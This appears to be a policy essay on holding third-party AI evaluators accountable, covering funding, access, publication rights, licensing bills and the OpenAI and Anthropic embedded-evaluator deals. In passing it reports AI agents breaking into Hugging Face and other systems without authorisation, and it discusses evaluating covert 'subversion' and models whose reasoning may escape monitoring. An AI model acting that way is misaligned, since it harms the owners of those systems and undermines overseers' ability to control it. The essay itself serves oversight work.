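# Accountability mechanisms for independent third-party AI evaluators

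## What it means to hold an AI evaluator to account

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations that test AI models, or check developers' safety claims, from outside the company that builds the model. They include non-profit research groups such as METR and Transluce and at least one large consulting firm, Accenture. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that has pushed for laws on private evaluators, estimated that there are a few dozen such organisations worldwide. Accountability mechanisms allow someone else to make an evaluator explain its work, question it, judge it and impose consequences based on that judgement. Possible mechanisms include licensing rules, inspections, forecast scores, published dissents and appeals.

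### What evaluators do

An evaluator tests a model by giving it questions or staged scenarios and analysing its responses. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a computer system or help with dangerous biology. Others look for conduct such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended, meaning that the outside team uses its own methods to reach a claim about one capability or risk. For GPT-5, the areas tested included long stretches of autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Each claim covers the model in one set-up. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether the results hold anywhere else.

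Auditing an AI company covers much more than testing its models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The paper favors this wider scope because risk comes from software, hardware and management in combination, and because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. For example, a model might refuse every request for malware while its developer keeps the model's files on a poorly secured server, which questioning the model would not reveal. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) also notes that verifying claims and measuring against standards are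 separate tasks. A company that promised little can keep all its promises and still fall short of a decent standard.

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer, with access to internal systems and people. They may test models there, audit practices or do some of both. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for its staff to spend six weeks on site from early December 2026, working with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps internal. They will read the raw reasoning text those models produce and review OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. The pilot is much narrower than a company audit, but it goes deeper than anyone could go through the public product.

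### Why evaluators matter now

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Admissions of similar failures followed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and in November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that in his view showed a "loss of control". Anthropic has reported four cases of its Claude models entering other people's systems without authorisation, and Meta has disclosed a testing incident. Outside testing also caused problems. OpenAI disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which the test configuration let models act beyond their intended boundaries.

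Developers responded with pledges. In mid-September Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the same. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that hears from all of these, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the company's first embedded evaluators. Safety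 researchers immediately objected that the access fell far short of Altman's promise, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### Bovens's definition, applied to an evaluator

People use "accountability" for almost anything they like in an institution. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, defines it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A relationship that lacks any of these elements is not accountability. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but little in his definition is specific to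 it.

The actor here is the evaluator, but an evaluation may involve a lead organisation, a subcontractor, individual specialists and, increasingly, AI agents that read the transcripts. This can create what Bovens calls the "problem of many hands", where so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. The practical course is to hold the organisation that signs the report responsible for all of it. A professional body could also discipline individuals, as medical tribunals do with doctors.

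To explain itself, an evaluator must publish not only a score but also what it tested, for how long, what it could not access, and why the evidence supports its conclusion. It must be obliged to give this account to a forum, since a voluntary explanation does not meet the definition. The forum must then be able to ask questions, such as why the evaluator stopped after four days or left out certain runs. Finally, the forum judges the quality of the work at least as much as whether the finding was right, because a careful test can still miss a danger.

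Bovens chose the word "consequences" over "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still get results. The consequence may be bad publicity, or it may come from a different body, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament acts on it. An evaluator could lose a licence, a grant, a contract or its reputation. The relationship counts as accountability even if no penalty is imposed, as long as one is possible. Without that possibility, Bovens argues, the actor is only providing information without commitment.

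The forum could be the developer, a funder, a regulator, a court or the public. The developer is the strongest forum in practice because it sees much of the work and can end the relationship, but it is also the worst placed because the evaluator is there to judge it. A funder can demand reports and cut off money, but may not have the technical staff to tell a good test from a poor one. A regulator can compel answers and withdraw permission to practise if the law gives it those powers. A court gets involved only when somebody sues, usually after the harm has happened. The public can read what the evaluator publishes, complain and trust someone else instead. Bovens left open whether answering to public panels and interest groups amounts to full accountability, because these groups often cannot pass judgement or impose consequences.

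Under the White House accord, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. The committee will see evidence that the public will not, but it belongs to the organisation under evaluation. It is therefore an accountability forum for Transluce mainly in the sense that a company's audit committee is one for its accountants.

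### Independence, transparency and competence

In this field, independence means freedom from the evaluated company in money, appointment, access and publication. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) adds freedom from whoever supplies the computing power and other infrastructure, as well as the ability to repeat tests and sustain the work over time. A wealthy former engineer who tested public chatbots with her own money and published whatever she liked would be about as independent as anyone could be. But if she botched a test and a company lost customers over it, she could decline to discuss it, because there is no forum short of a lawsuit where she would have to answer for the mistake.

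SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, provided an example of transparency when it disclosed the conditions under which it evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to NPR, OpenAI had agreed to five business days and SecureBio got four, while the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows states that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. SecureBio also cut the scope of its assessment. Anyone can read this disclosure and discount the findings accordingly, but it gives no one the power to order a longer test or to penalise an evaluator that concludes too much from a short one.

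Competence is also different from accountability. Suppose a developer hires the best biosecurity team in the world, the team signs a nondisclosure agreement, and the developer announces that the experts found no serious problem. The experts may well be right, but the people who rely on the announcement cannot question them.

Accountability and independence can also conflict. An evaluator that answers only to the developer is accountable in Bovens's sense, but it has given up its independence to become so. A description of an evaluator as accountable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies to whom.

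### False assurance and false alarm

An evaluator can err by finding a dangerous system or practice acceptable (false assurance) or by finding an acceptable one dangerous (a false alarm).

False assurance largely harms people outside the contract: users, businesses whose systems an agent breaks into, and the general public. The developer bears some of the harm through lawsuits and lost customers. A false alarm harms the developer most, by delaying revenue and taking up engineers' time, though customers also have to wait for a product that was fine.

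Some invented figures show how far this can separate a client's interests from everyone else's. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *A* the cost of a false alarm and *H* the cost of false assurance. Approving the model has an expected error cost of *pH* and refusing it has one of (1 − *p*)*A*, so refusal is the better choice when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *H*). Suppose a false alarm costs $50 million, all of which the developer bears, and false assurance costs $2 billion, of which the developer bears $200 million.

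| | Cost of false alarm | Cost of false assurance | Refuse when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $50 million | $2 billion | 2.4% |
| Developer alone | $50 million | $200 million | 20% |

If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the expected cost to everyone together is $200 million if it is approved and $45 million if it is refused. The developer's own expected cost is $20 million if the model is approved and the same $45 million if it is refused. A developer that considers only its own costs would want this model approved, and would prefer an evaluator that tends to approve such models.

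Timing makes the problem worse, because the client learns about an alarm immediately and knows its own system well enough to argue that the alarm was false. A false assurance may not come to light for years, or ever if nothing goes wrong. An evaluator is therefore more likely to lose its next engagement by raising too many alarms than by missing problems.

AI companies can give evaluators things of value other than money. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI for its pilot, and METR says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products. METR disclosed that this free use, together with its work on unreleased models, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". None of this shows that any evaluator has distorted its findings.

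Clients can also punish false assurance. A developer that has been through a public disaster has reason to want a stricter evaluator, and lawsuits increase the share of the harm it bears. If that share rose from $200 million to $1 billion in the example, the developer's threshold would drop from 20% to under 5%. A client can also be biased in the opposite direction. For example, a donor that exists to warn about AI might be quite forgiving of false alarms.

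### The argument for accountability

The argument for holding evaluators to account starts with the claim that their findings guide decisions. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes evaluations as part of a cycle of tests, fixes and further tests before a developer decides on release. Under the White House accord, the findings also go to a board committee responsible for seeing that the company fixes problems. The developer still makes the decision and may ignore the evaluator, but customers, insurers and lawmakers may act on a favourable finding even when it changes nothing inside the company.

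Outsiders also cannot see an evaluator's work. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant deep access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some of this secrecy is legitimate, since a full account of a security weakness would help attackers, but it still prevents readers from examining the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions.

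Economists and political scientists call this a principal–agent problem. One party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who knows more about how the task is going and has interests of its own. A report of "no serious problems found" looks the same after a month of careful testing as after an afternoon of cursory testing, so an evaluator can save effort, or please somebody else, without the principal noticing. In AI evaluation, the developer signs the agreement while the public relies on the result, so an evaluator could serve the developer well and still fail the public. Bovens's framework helps a little here, because a forum, such as a court, can hold people to account without being their principal.

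The remaining premise is that evaluators make mistakes and have interests. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach is the best-documented case of these difficulties. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that three outside researchers initially had two days on site and eventually had six. They had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers deserve credit for disclosing these limitations, which do not prove their conclusions wrong but could easily let a wrong conclusion through.

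Evaluators can have conflicts of interest. Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses while its embedded staff evaluate Anthropic, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Hiring qualified people without such ties would be difficult. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard who has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies at some point in their careers.

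These premises imply that someone must be able to check evaluators' work and correct it, if we also assume that the benefits of checking outweigh the time it takes. Bovens warns of accountability "excesses", where overly rigorous control turns an agency into a rule-obsessed bureaucracy, and an evaluator with four days to test a model cannot spend two of them filling in forms. Reputation is not an adequate substitute for checking, because it depends on mistakes becoming visible, and false assurance is the mistake most likely to stay hidden. The argument therefore supports a power to check any evaluation, exercised on some of them. The premises do not determine how much checking is worthwhile.

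### Who checks the checkers?

If hidden work, mistakes and private interests are reasons to check evaluators, they are equally reasons to check whoever oversees them. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The new body could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It would also handle confidential material, make mistakes and recruit from the same few dozen organisations. The paper was itself written partly by staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three of the four evaluators now working with OpenAI. The new body would therefore need its own overseer, which would need another in turn, without end.

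Evaluators and the bodies that check them can all answer to one another, so accountability doesn't require the endless chain of higher checkers that the objection assumes. Bovens describes "horizontal" accountability, which includes mutual accountability between bodies of equal standing, and an older constitutional tradition in which courts, audit offices and parliaments each hold some power over the others. His concern with that tradition is abuse of power rather than infinite regress, but the same structure can apply to evaluators. A second evaluator could rerun part of the first one's tests, and the developer could point out factual errors in both reports. An oversight body could inspect the evaluators and publish its reasons, which the evaluators could challenge in court.

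A chain of reviews does not need to be endless. Suppose 10 of every 100 findings are wrong, and each review catches 70% of the remaining errors without adding new ones. One review leaves 3 wrong findings, two leave 0.9 and three leave about 0.3. At some point another review would catch too few errors to justify the work, and it is reasonable to stop.

Both replies depend on checkers who make different mistakes and have different interests. If 5 of the 10 errors in the example came from a blind spot that every reviewer shares, one review would leave 6.5 wrong findings, two would leave about 5.5, and no number of reviews would leave fewer than 5. Shared blind spots are quite likely in a field where people have worked together for years. METR, for example, disclosed that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Differing interests matter because checkers who each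 need the next one's goodwill may all be lenient.

OpenAI's four embedded evaluators do not yet form a circle of this kind. ITPro lists their assignments as covert misbehaviour for Apollo Research, training runs for Goodfire, alignment and monitoring for METR, and OpenAI's own alignment tests for Transluce. These may overlap slightly, but none of the four is assigned to repeat another's work, and nobody could do so for an unreleased model without OpenAI's permission.

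## Who pays, admits and licenses evaluators

A developer can put pressure on an outside evaluator because it may pay the evaluator's fee, it decides who may look at which systems, and its contract can limit what the evaluator tells the public. Removing one of these sources of pressure tends to leave the others in place. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. The report then costs the evaluator $1.5 million in expected income. If a charity pays instead, that loss disappears, but the evaluator is still 30 percentage points more likely to lose access, without which it cannot test an unreleased model.

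Developers have respectable reasons to keep some control. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the information a company guards most closely may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. For instance, a design that makes a model cheaper to train may also make its reasoning harder to read. Rivals would like to know about such a design, but anyone assessing whether the company can still supervise the model should know about it too.

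### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research piloted an embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with one researcher each. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

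OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Readers knew that something was missing but had little way to tell whether it mattered. Both organisations said they expected more openness about redactions in future work.

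### OpenAI's November agreements

The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce vary considerably. OpenAI says access depends on what each evaluation needs. It may include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with researchers and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at various stages of training).

Apollo has the most closely specified task. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months on the risk of "subversion", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo's access is limited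 to these claims and to specific models and periods.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results its developer wants). METR sets its own priorities within that run and can follow up its findings with new experiments. OpenAI chose the scope, though, and Mother Jones points to a footnote in which the company concedes that METR proposed a broader one in October. If a smaller run produced a deceptive model, METR's report could be accurate and still not mention it. A second METR project, on the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, has only preliminary agreement.

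Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but a team that helps fix a training run is poorly placed to judge it afterwards. Transluce, which will review OpenAI's alignment tests, will have access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

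In many cases, OpenAI approves the individual members of an evaluator's team and which of its employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones. Apollo can suggest employees for its list, but OpenAI selects them. If someone outside the list approaches Apollo with confidential research information, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before continuing the conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people not yet on a list.

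Apollo may publish what it learned from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or look for the gap in the logs if it has access to them. If OpenAI declines, Apollo cannot publish the claim without independent evidence, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits its conclusions.

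The rule keeps hearsay out of published reports, which is reasonable because an engineer can easily misremember or misunderstand. But a request for attestation also reveals to the company what somebody has said. If the list of approved employees is short, a manager could probably work out who said it.

**Withholding and redaction.** OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information from what it publishes, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not do either simply because the information is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

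That promise will be difficult to police. A log showing that a model deceived its supervisors may also reveal how OpenAI trains its models, so the company could cite the need to protect its training methods when it is mainly worried about the evidence of deception. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo asked for more, seeking access equal to an employee's and arguing that evaluators should be able to take their findings to a suitable outside audience even when the developer objects.

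Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and detectability. Each is to list the questions Apollo could not assess. This is a clear improvement on the summer pilot because readers will at least learn where the gaps are.

Transluce takes no fee for its pilot, and METR publishes an account of its ties to AI companies. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire's motives, but a ban on fees would not remove the influence a developer has when it can offer to buy its evaluator.

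Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between an evaluator and a developer, to address the risk that an evaluator goes easy on a future employer. Under US law, an accounting firm generally cannot audit a listed company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. In AI evaluation, a long waiting period would restrict an already small pool of qualified people. Applying it only to those who personally signed a report on the company would affect far fewer of them.

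### Altman's September pledge

On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The November agreements fall short of the ordinary meaning of that phrase. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. For example, evaluators who do not know that a project exists will not think to request its files.

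Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the access the company gives, writing that evaluators will see some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for the claims being assessed. A spokesperson added that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both points are fair, and OpenAI did call this a first phase, but they don't show that evaluators have the same access as an employee.

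OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than what Altman asked for. Mowshowitz notes that the company did not mention the September pledge, and fears that it is quietly retreating. He also welcomes the programme, because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners. The coming reports will be a better test than the announcement. If they list many questions that Apollo or METR could not assess, that will support the critics' complaint.

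### The October dismissals

Less than three weeks after the pledge, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. On 1 October OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

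The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that a manager told him, only verbally, that the company was firing him over the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprints. Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. All three deny sharing confidential information. They had been warning colleagues that new model designs could make AI systems harder to monitor.

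OpenAI replied on 9 October with a note from its research leaders, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The leaders cite a breach of trust that goes beyond what the researchers' public letter described, and deny that raising safety concerns played any part in the firings. They give no details, saying the company keeps employment matters private.

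According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI was investigating a leak about its model designs, and Balesni says its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt, then at Redwood, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation as a METR contractor. He denies leaking anything to the press. Balesni and Korbak say the company cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, but that this was not the only reason. Wang says the company told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says that she had asked OpenAI to remove her access and it failed to do so, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

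Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the public evidence. A company is entitled to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and OpenAI could hold evidence that it does not want to publish. But an employer with a bad motive would probably give much the same explanation. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed a further agreement with METR six weeks later, so it did not pull back entirely, but the restrictions on staff contact lend some support to a narrower version of that fear.

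The dismissals matter for evaluation even if OpenAI was right about all three. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and he wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Employees who don't know which conversations could get them sacked will say as little as possible. Evaluators would then lose information even if the developer never refused a request.

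### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic has so far used several funding arrangements at once. On 18 September it announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that the agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can do the same for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

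On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator "meaningfully independent". According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter says that an evaluator should at a minimum not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture has trouble meeting the second condition because it also promotes Anthropic's tools to its corporate clients. The evaluation fee may be the lesser concern. Spread evenly, $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year, small beside Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But a finding that Claude is unsafe could hurt a consulting business built partly on installing Claude.

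METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced by the company on 15 October, gives the evaluator much more freedom. Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted material.

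Excluding architecture could matter a great deal. The researchers OpenAI dismissed were worried that a new design might let a model reason without leaving a record people can read. METR could examine every log from such a model and still not learn why the logs had become less informative. It could report that the restriction prevented it from reaching a conclusion, which would be useful but would not replace the missing analysis.

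Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing permanent examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison counts against the company. He says banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice, while six people with employee-level access will spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. A bank also cannot ask its examiners to leave, a difference Krell does not raise.

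Most of Anthropic's outside evaluators will have less freedom than METR. Reuters describes a system with three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can make redactions, which they may challenge publicly. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after the current review. This makes sense as a trial period, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

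The publication rules can be set side by side:

| Arrangement | Can the developer stop publication? | What can it remove? | Can the evaluator tell readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | The parties agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
| Apollo at OpenAI | It can block claims from staff conversations that Apollo cannot establish independently | Confidential information, including supporting evidence | Yes, including the effect on its conclusions |
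| SecureBio at Anthropic | Yes, its approval is necessary | Anything, in effect | Only with approval |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Material in narrow, predefined categories | Yes, and it can dispute the removal |

Anthropic had already tried a weaker form of editorial control in the spring of 2026, when three outside groups, including METR, studied how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) states that its contractual right of review covered only privacy, misuse, confidential information and research accuracy, and that the researchers could publish inconvenient results. It altered or removed fewer than 5% of the categories in each study and told the researchers which ones and why. The accuracy clause deserves some suspicion, since a company can easily mistake a finding it dislikes for an error. The studies were also about ordinary users, and an awkward result about them harms a developer much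 less than a finding that its model is dangerous.

### Can an evaluator be independent if the developer chooses it?

Experts told Reuters that the independence of evaluators is in doubt because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. A developer's choice of evaluator can skew results even if everyone is honest. For example, if ten conscientious evaluators differ only in how much evidence they need before they call a model dangerous, the most lenient might fail 5% of a set of borderline models, the next 10%, and so on up to 50% for the strictest. Evaluators picked at random would fail 27.5% of the models on average, but a developer that always picked the most lenient would see only 5% fail.

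Developers do not always want the most lenient evaluator, however, because a company that needs to convince customers or lawmakers gains little from an evaluator that approves everything. Evaluators chosen by developers can also produce unwelcome findings. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and METR's report laid the groundwork for what The Wall Street Journal calls the first great national panic over AI safety. OpenAI then brought in METR again. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research, which NPR reports heightened concern about AI systems that build their successors.

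So the claim that such evaluators *cannot* be independent is too strong. But the examples come from a period of intense public attention, when dropping METR would have looked terrible. They are weaker evidence about what a developer will do when public attention is lower, or about the evaluators it never invited. If independence means freedom in appointment as well as in money, access and publication, an evaluator that the developer selects is by definition not fully independent, however honest its work.

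Changing who chooses evaluators creates other problems. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. A government that shared Sacks's view could exclude METR, and another government could exclude evaluators it considered too friendly to industry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few entities.

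### Pooled funding

A pooled fund would collect money from several developers and use it to pay evaluators. Anthropic says that funding should in the long run come from pooled or government sources, and that it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent.

Pooling fees in a fund does little unless the fund's managers also choose the evaluator. If the developer still chooses, the evaluator in the earlier example could still lose $1.5 million by writing a harsh report, because the developer can select someone else next year and the fund will pay the replacement. The evaluator avoids this risk only if the fund's managers make the appointment and ignore the developer's displeasure. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested similar changes to how factory auditors were paid and assigned.

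A developer could still reasonably object to an evaluator that has weak security or employs someone who recently worked for a rival. One compromise is to let the fund draw three names and the developer strike out one, much as lawyers can reject some jurors. In the example of the ten evaluators, a developer that always struck out the strictest of the three would lower the average failure rate from 27.5% to about 21%. If it could pick its favourite of the three, the rate would fall to about 14%. The effect of striking out one name is far smaller than that of a free choice of evaluator.

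Access is the harder problem. A fund can appoint whomever it likes, but without a law or a binding contract, the developer can refuse to let the evaluator in. The developer could also stop contributing after a bad year. A long commitment would help, such as one requiring each member to pay for five years and admit whoever the fund appoints. The fund's managers would also need protection, since a board full of developers' representatives could bring back the old conflict of interest. Pooling addresses developers' financial influence over evaluators and can address their control over appointments, but publication rights have to come from the contract or legislation.

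### Licensing by the state

Under the independent verification organization (IVO) model, a government licenses or recognises private evaluators, who check developers against set criteria. The developer typically hires one of these evaluators. The state supervises a few evaluators instead of testing every model itself, which suits a government that has trouble hiring AI specialists. A law establishing this model has to specify who admits evaluators, which conflicts of interest disqualify them, what they must report and how they lose their status.

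California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025, was an early attempt to have a state approve AI evaluators. Under its spring 2025 text, the state attorney general would designate private bodies, then called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", for three years at a time. Applicants would have to submit a plan for auditing models and reducing risks, and the attorney general would consider each applicant's independence from the AI industry. The attorney general would also write conflict-of-interest rules, including rules on disclosing board members and donors. Each designated body would report annually to the attorney general and the legislature.

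A body could lose its designation if its plan was misleading, if it systematically failed to follow the plan, if it lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused significant harm. The last ground is easy to apply but rather crude. If a careful evaluator certifies 50 models, each with a 0.5% chance of causing significant harm, there is a 22% chance that at least one of them will. For a careless evaluator whose 50 models each carry a 2% risk, the chance is 64%, so it would avoid revocation on this ground more than a third of the time. Because this ground would punish some careful evaluators and miss some careless ones, the attorney general would also need to look at the quality of the work.

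The bill also offered developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage. This protection gives companies a reason to volunteer for certification, but it can also make them want a weaker evaluator. In the earlier example, the developer bore $200 million of the harm from a false assurance and preferred to hold a model back once the chance of danger exceeded 20%. If certification cut its share of the harm to $50 million, the same as its loss from a false alarm, it would prefer to hold the model back only once that chance exceeded 50%. Strict admission and supervision of evaluators are therefore more important when certification brings legal protection.

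AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in the same month, took the lighter approach of a public register. Its 2025 text would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out certain audits, let the public report auditors' misconduct, and restrict some financial and employment ties between auditors and the companies they audit. With a register, the state can see who is doing audits and the public has a place to send complaints, but enrolment does not by itself test an auditor's competence. Legislators can rewrite bills many times, so these two texts are more useful as contrasting designs than as a guide to current law.

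A licence limits which evaluators a developer can hire, but the developer may still choose the most lenient of them. Licensing deters leniency only if an evaluator's expected loss from losing its licence exceeds the extra income from being lenient. If leniency earns an evaluator an extra $1.5 million a year, and losing its licence would cost it $20 million, strictness is more profitable only when the yearly chance of getting caught is above 7.5%. A regulator that waits for a disaster is unlikely to catch lenient work that often, because most poor evaluations will not lead to one. The regulator would have to inspect the evaluator's files to see how it reached its findings.

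## Checking an evaluator's work

An overseer can check an evaluation by inspection or by re-performance. In an inspection, the overseer reads the evaluator's working papers, which are the plans, logs, calculations and notes behind a report. In a re-performance, someone other than the evaluator repeats the test. If either check turns up bad work, the overseer can impose a sanction, such as an order to correct the report, a fine or the loss of a licence. The prospect of a sanction gives evaluators a reason to make fewer errors.

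Suppose an evaluator reports that a model solved none of 40 hacking tasks. An inspector who reads the logs might find that the model's command line was broken in half the runs, so the model could not have succeeded in those runs. A second team that used its own software would probably get a different result and investigate why, but a team that reused the first evaluator's software would also get a score of zero.

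| Error | Can inspection catch it? | Can re-performance catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator reported a test it never ran | Yes, because there are no logs | Only if the true result is different |
| It left out runs that spoiled the result | Yes, if it kept every log | Usually |
| It made a mistake in its calculations | Yes | Not if the second team uses the same code |
| Its tasks were too narrow | Yes, if the inspector knows the subject | Not if the second team uses the same tasks |
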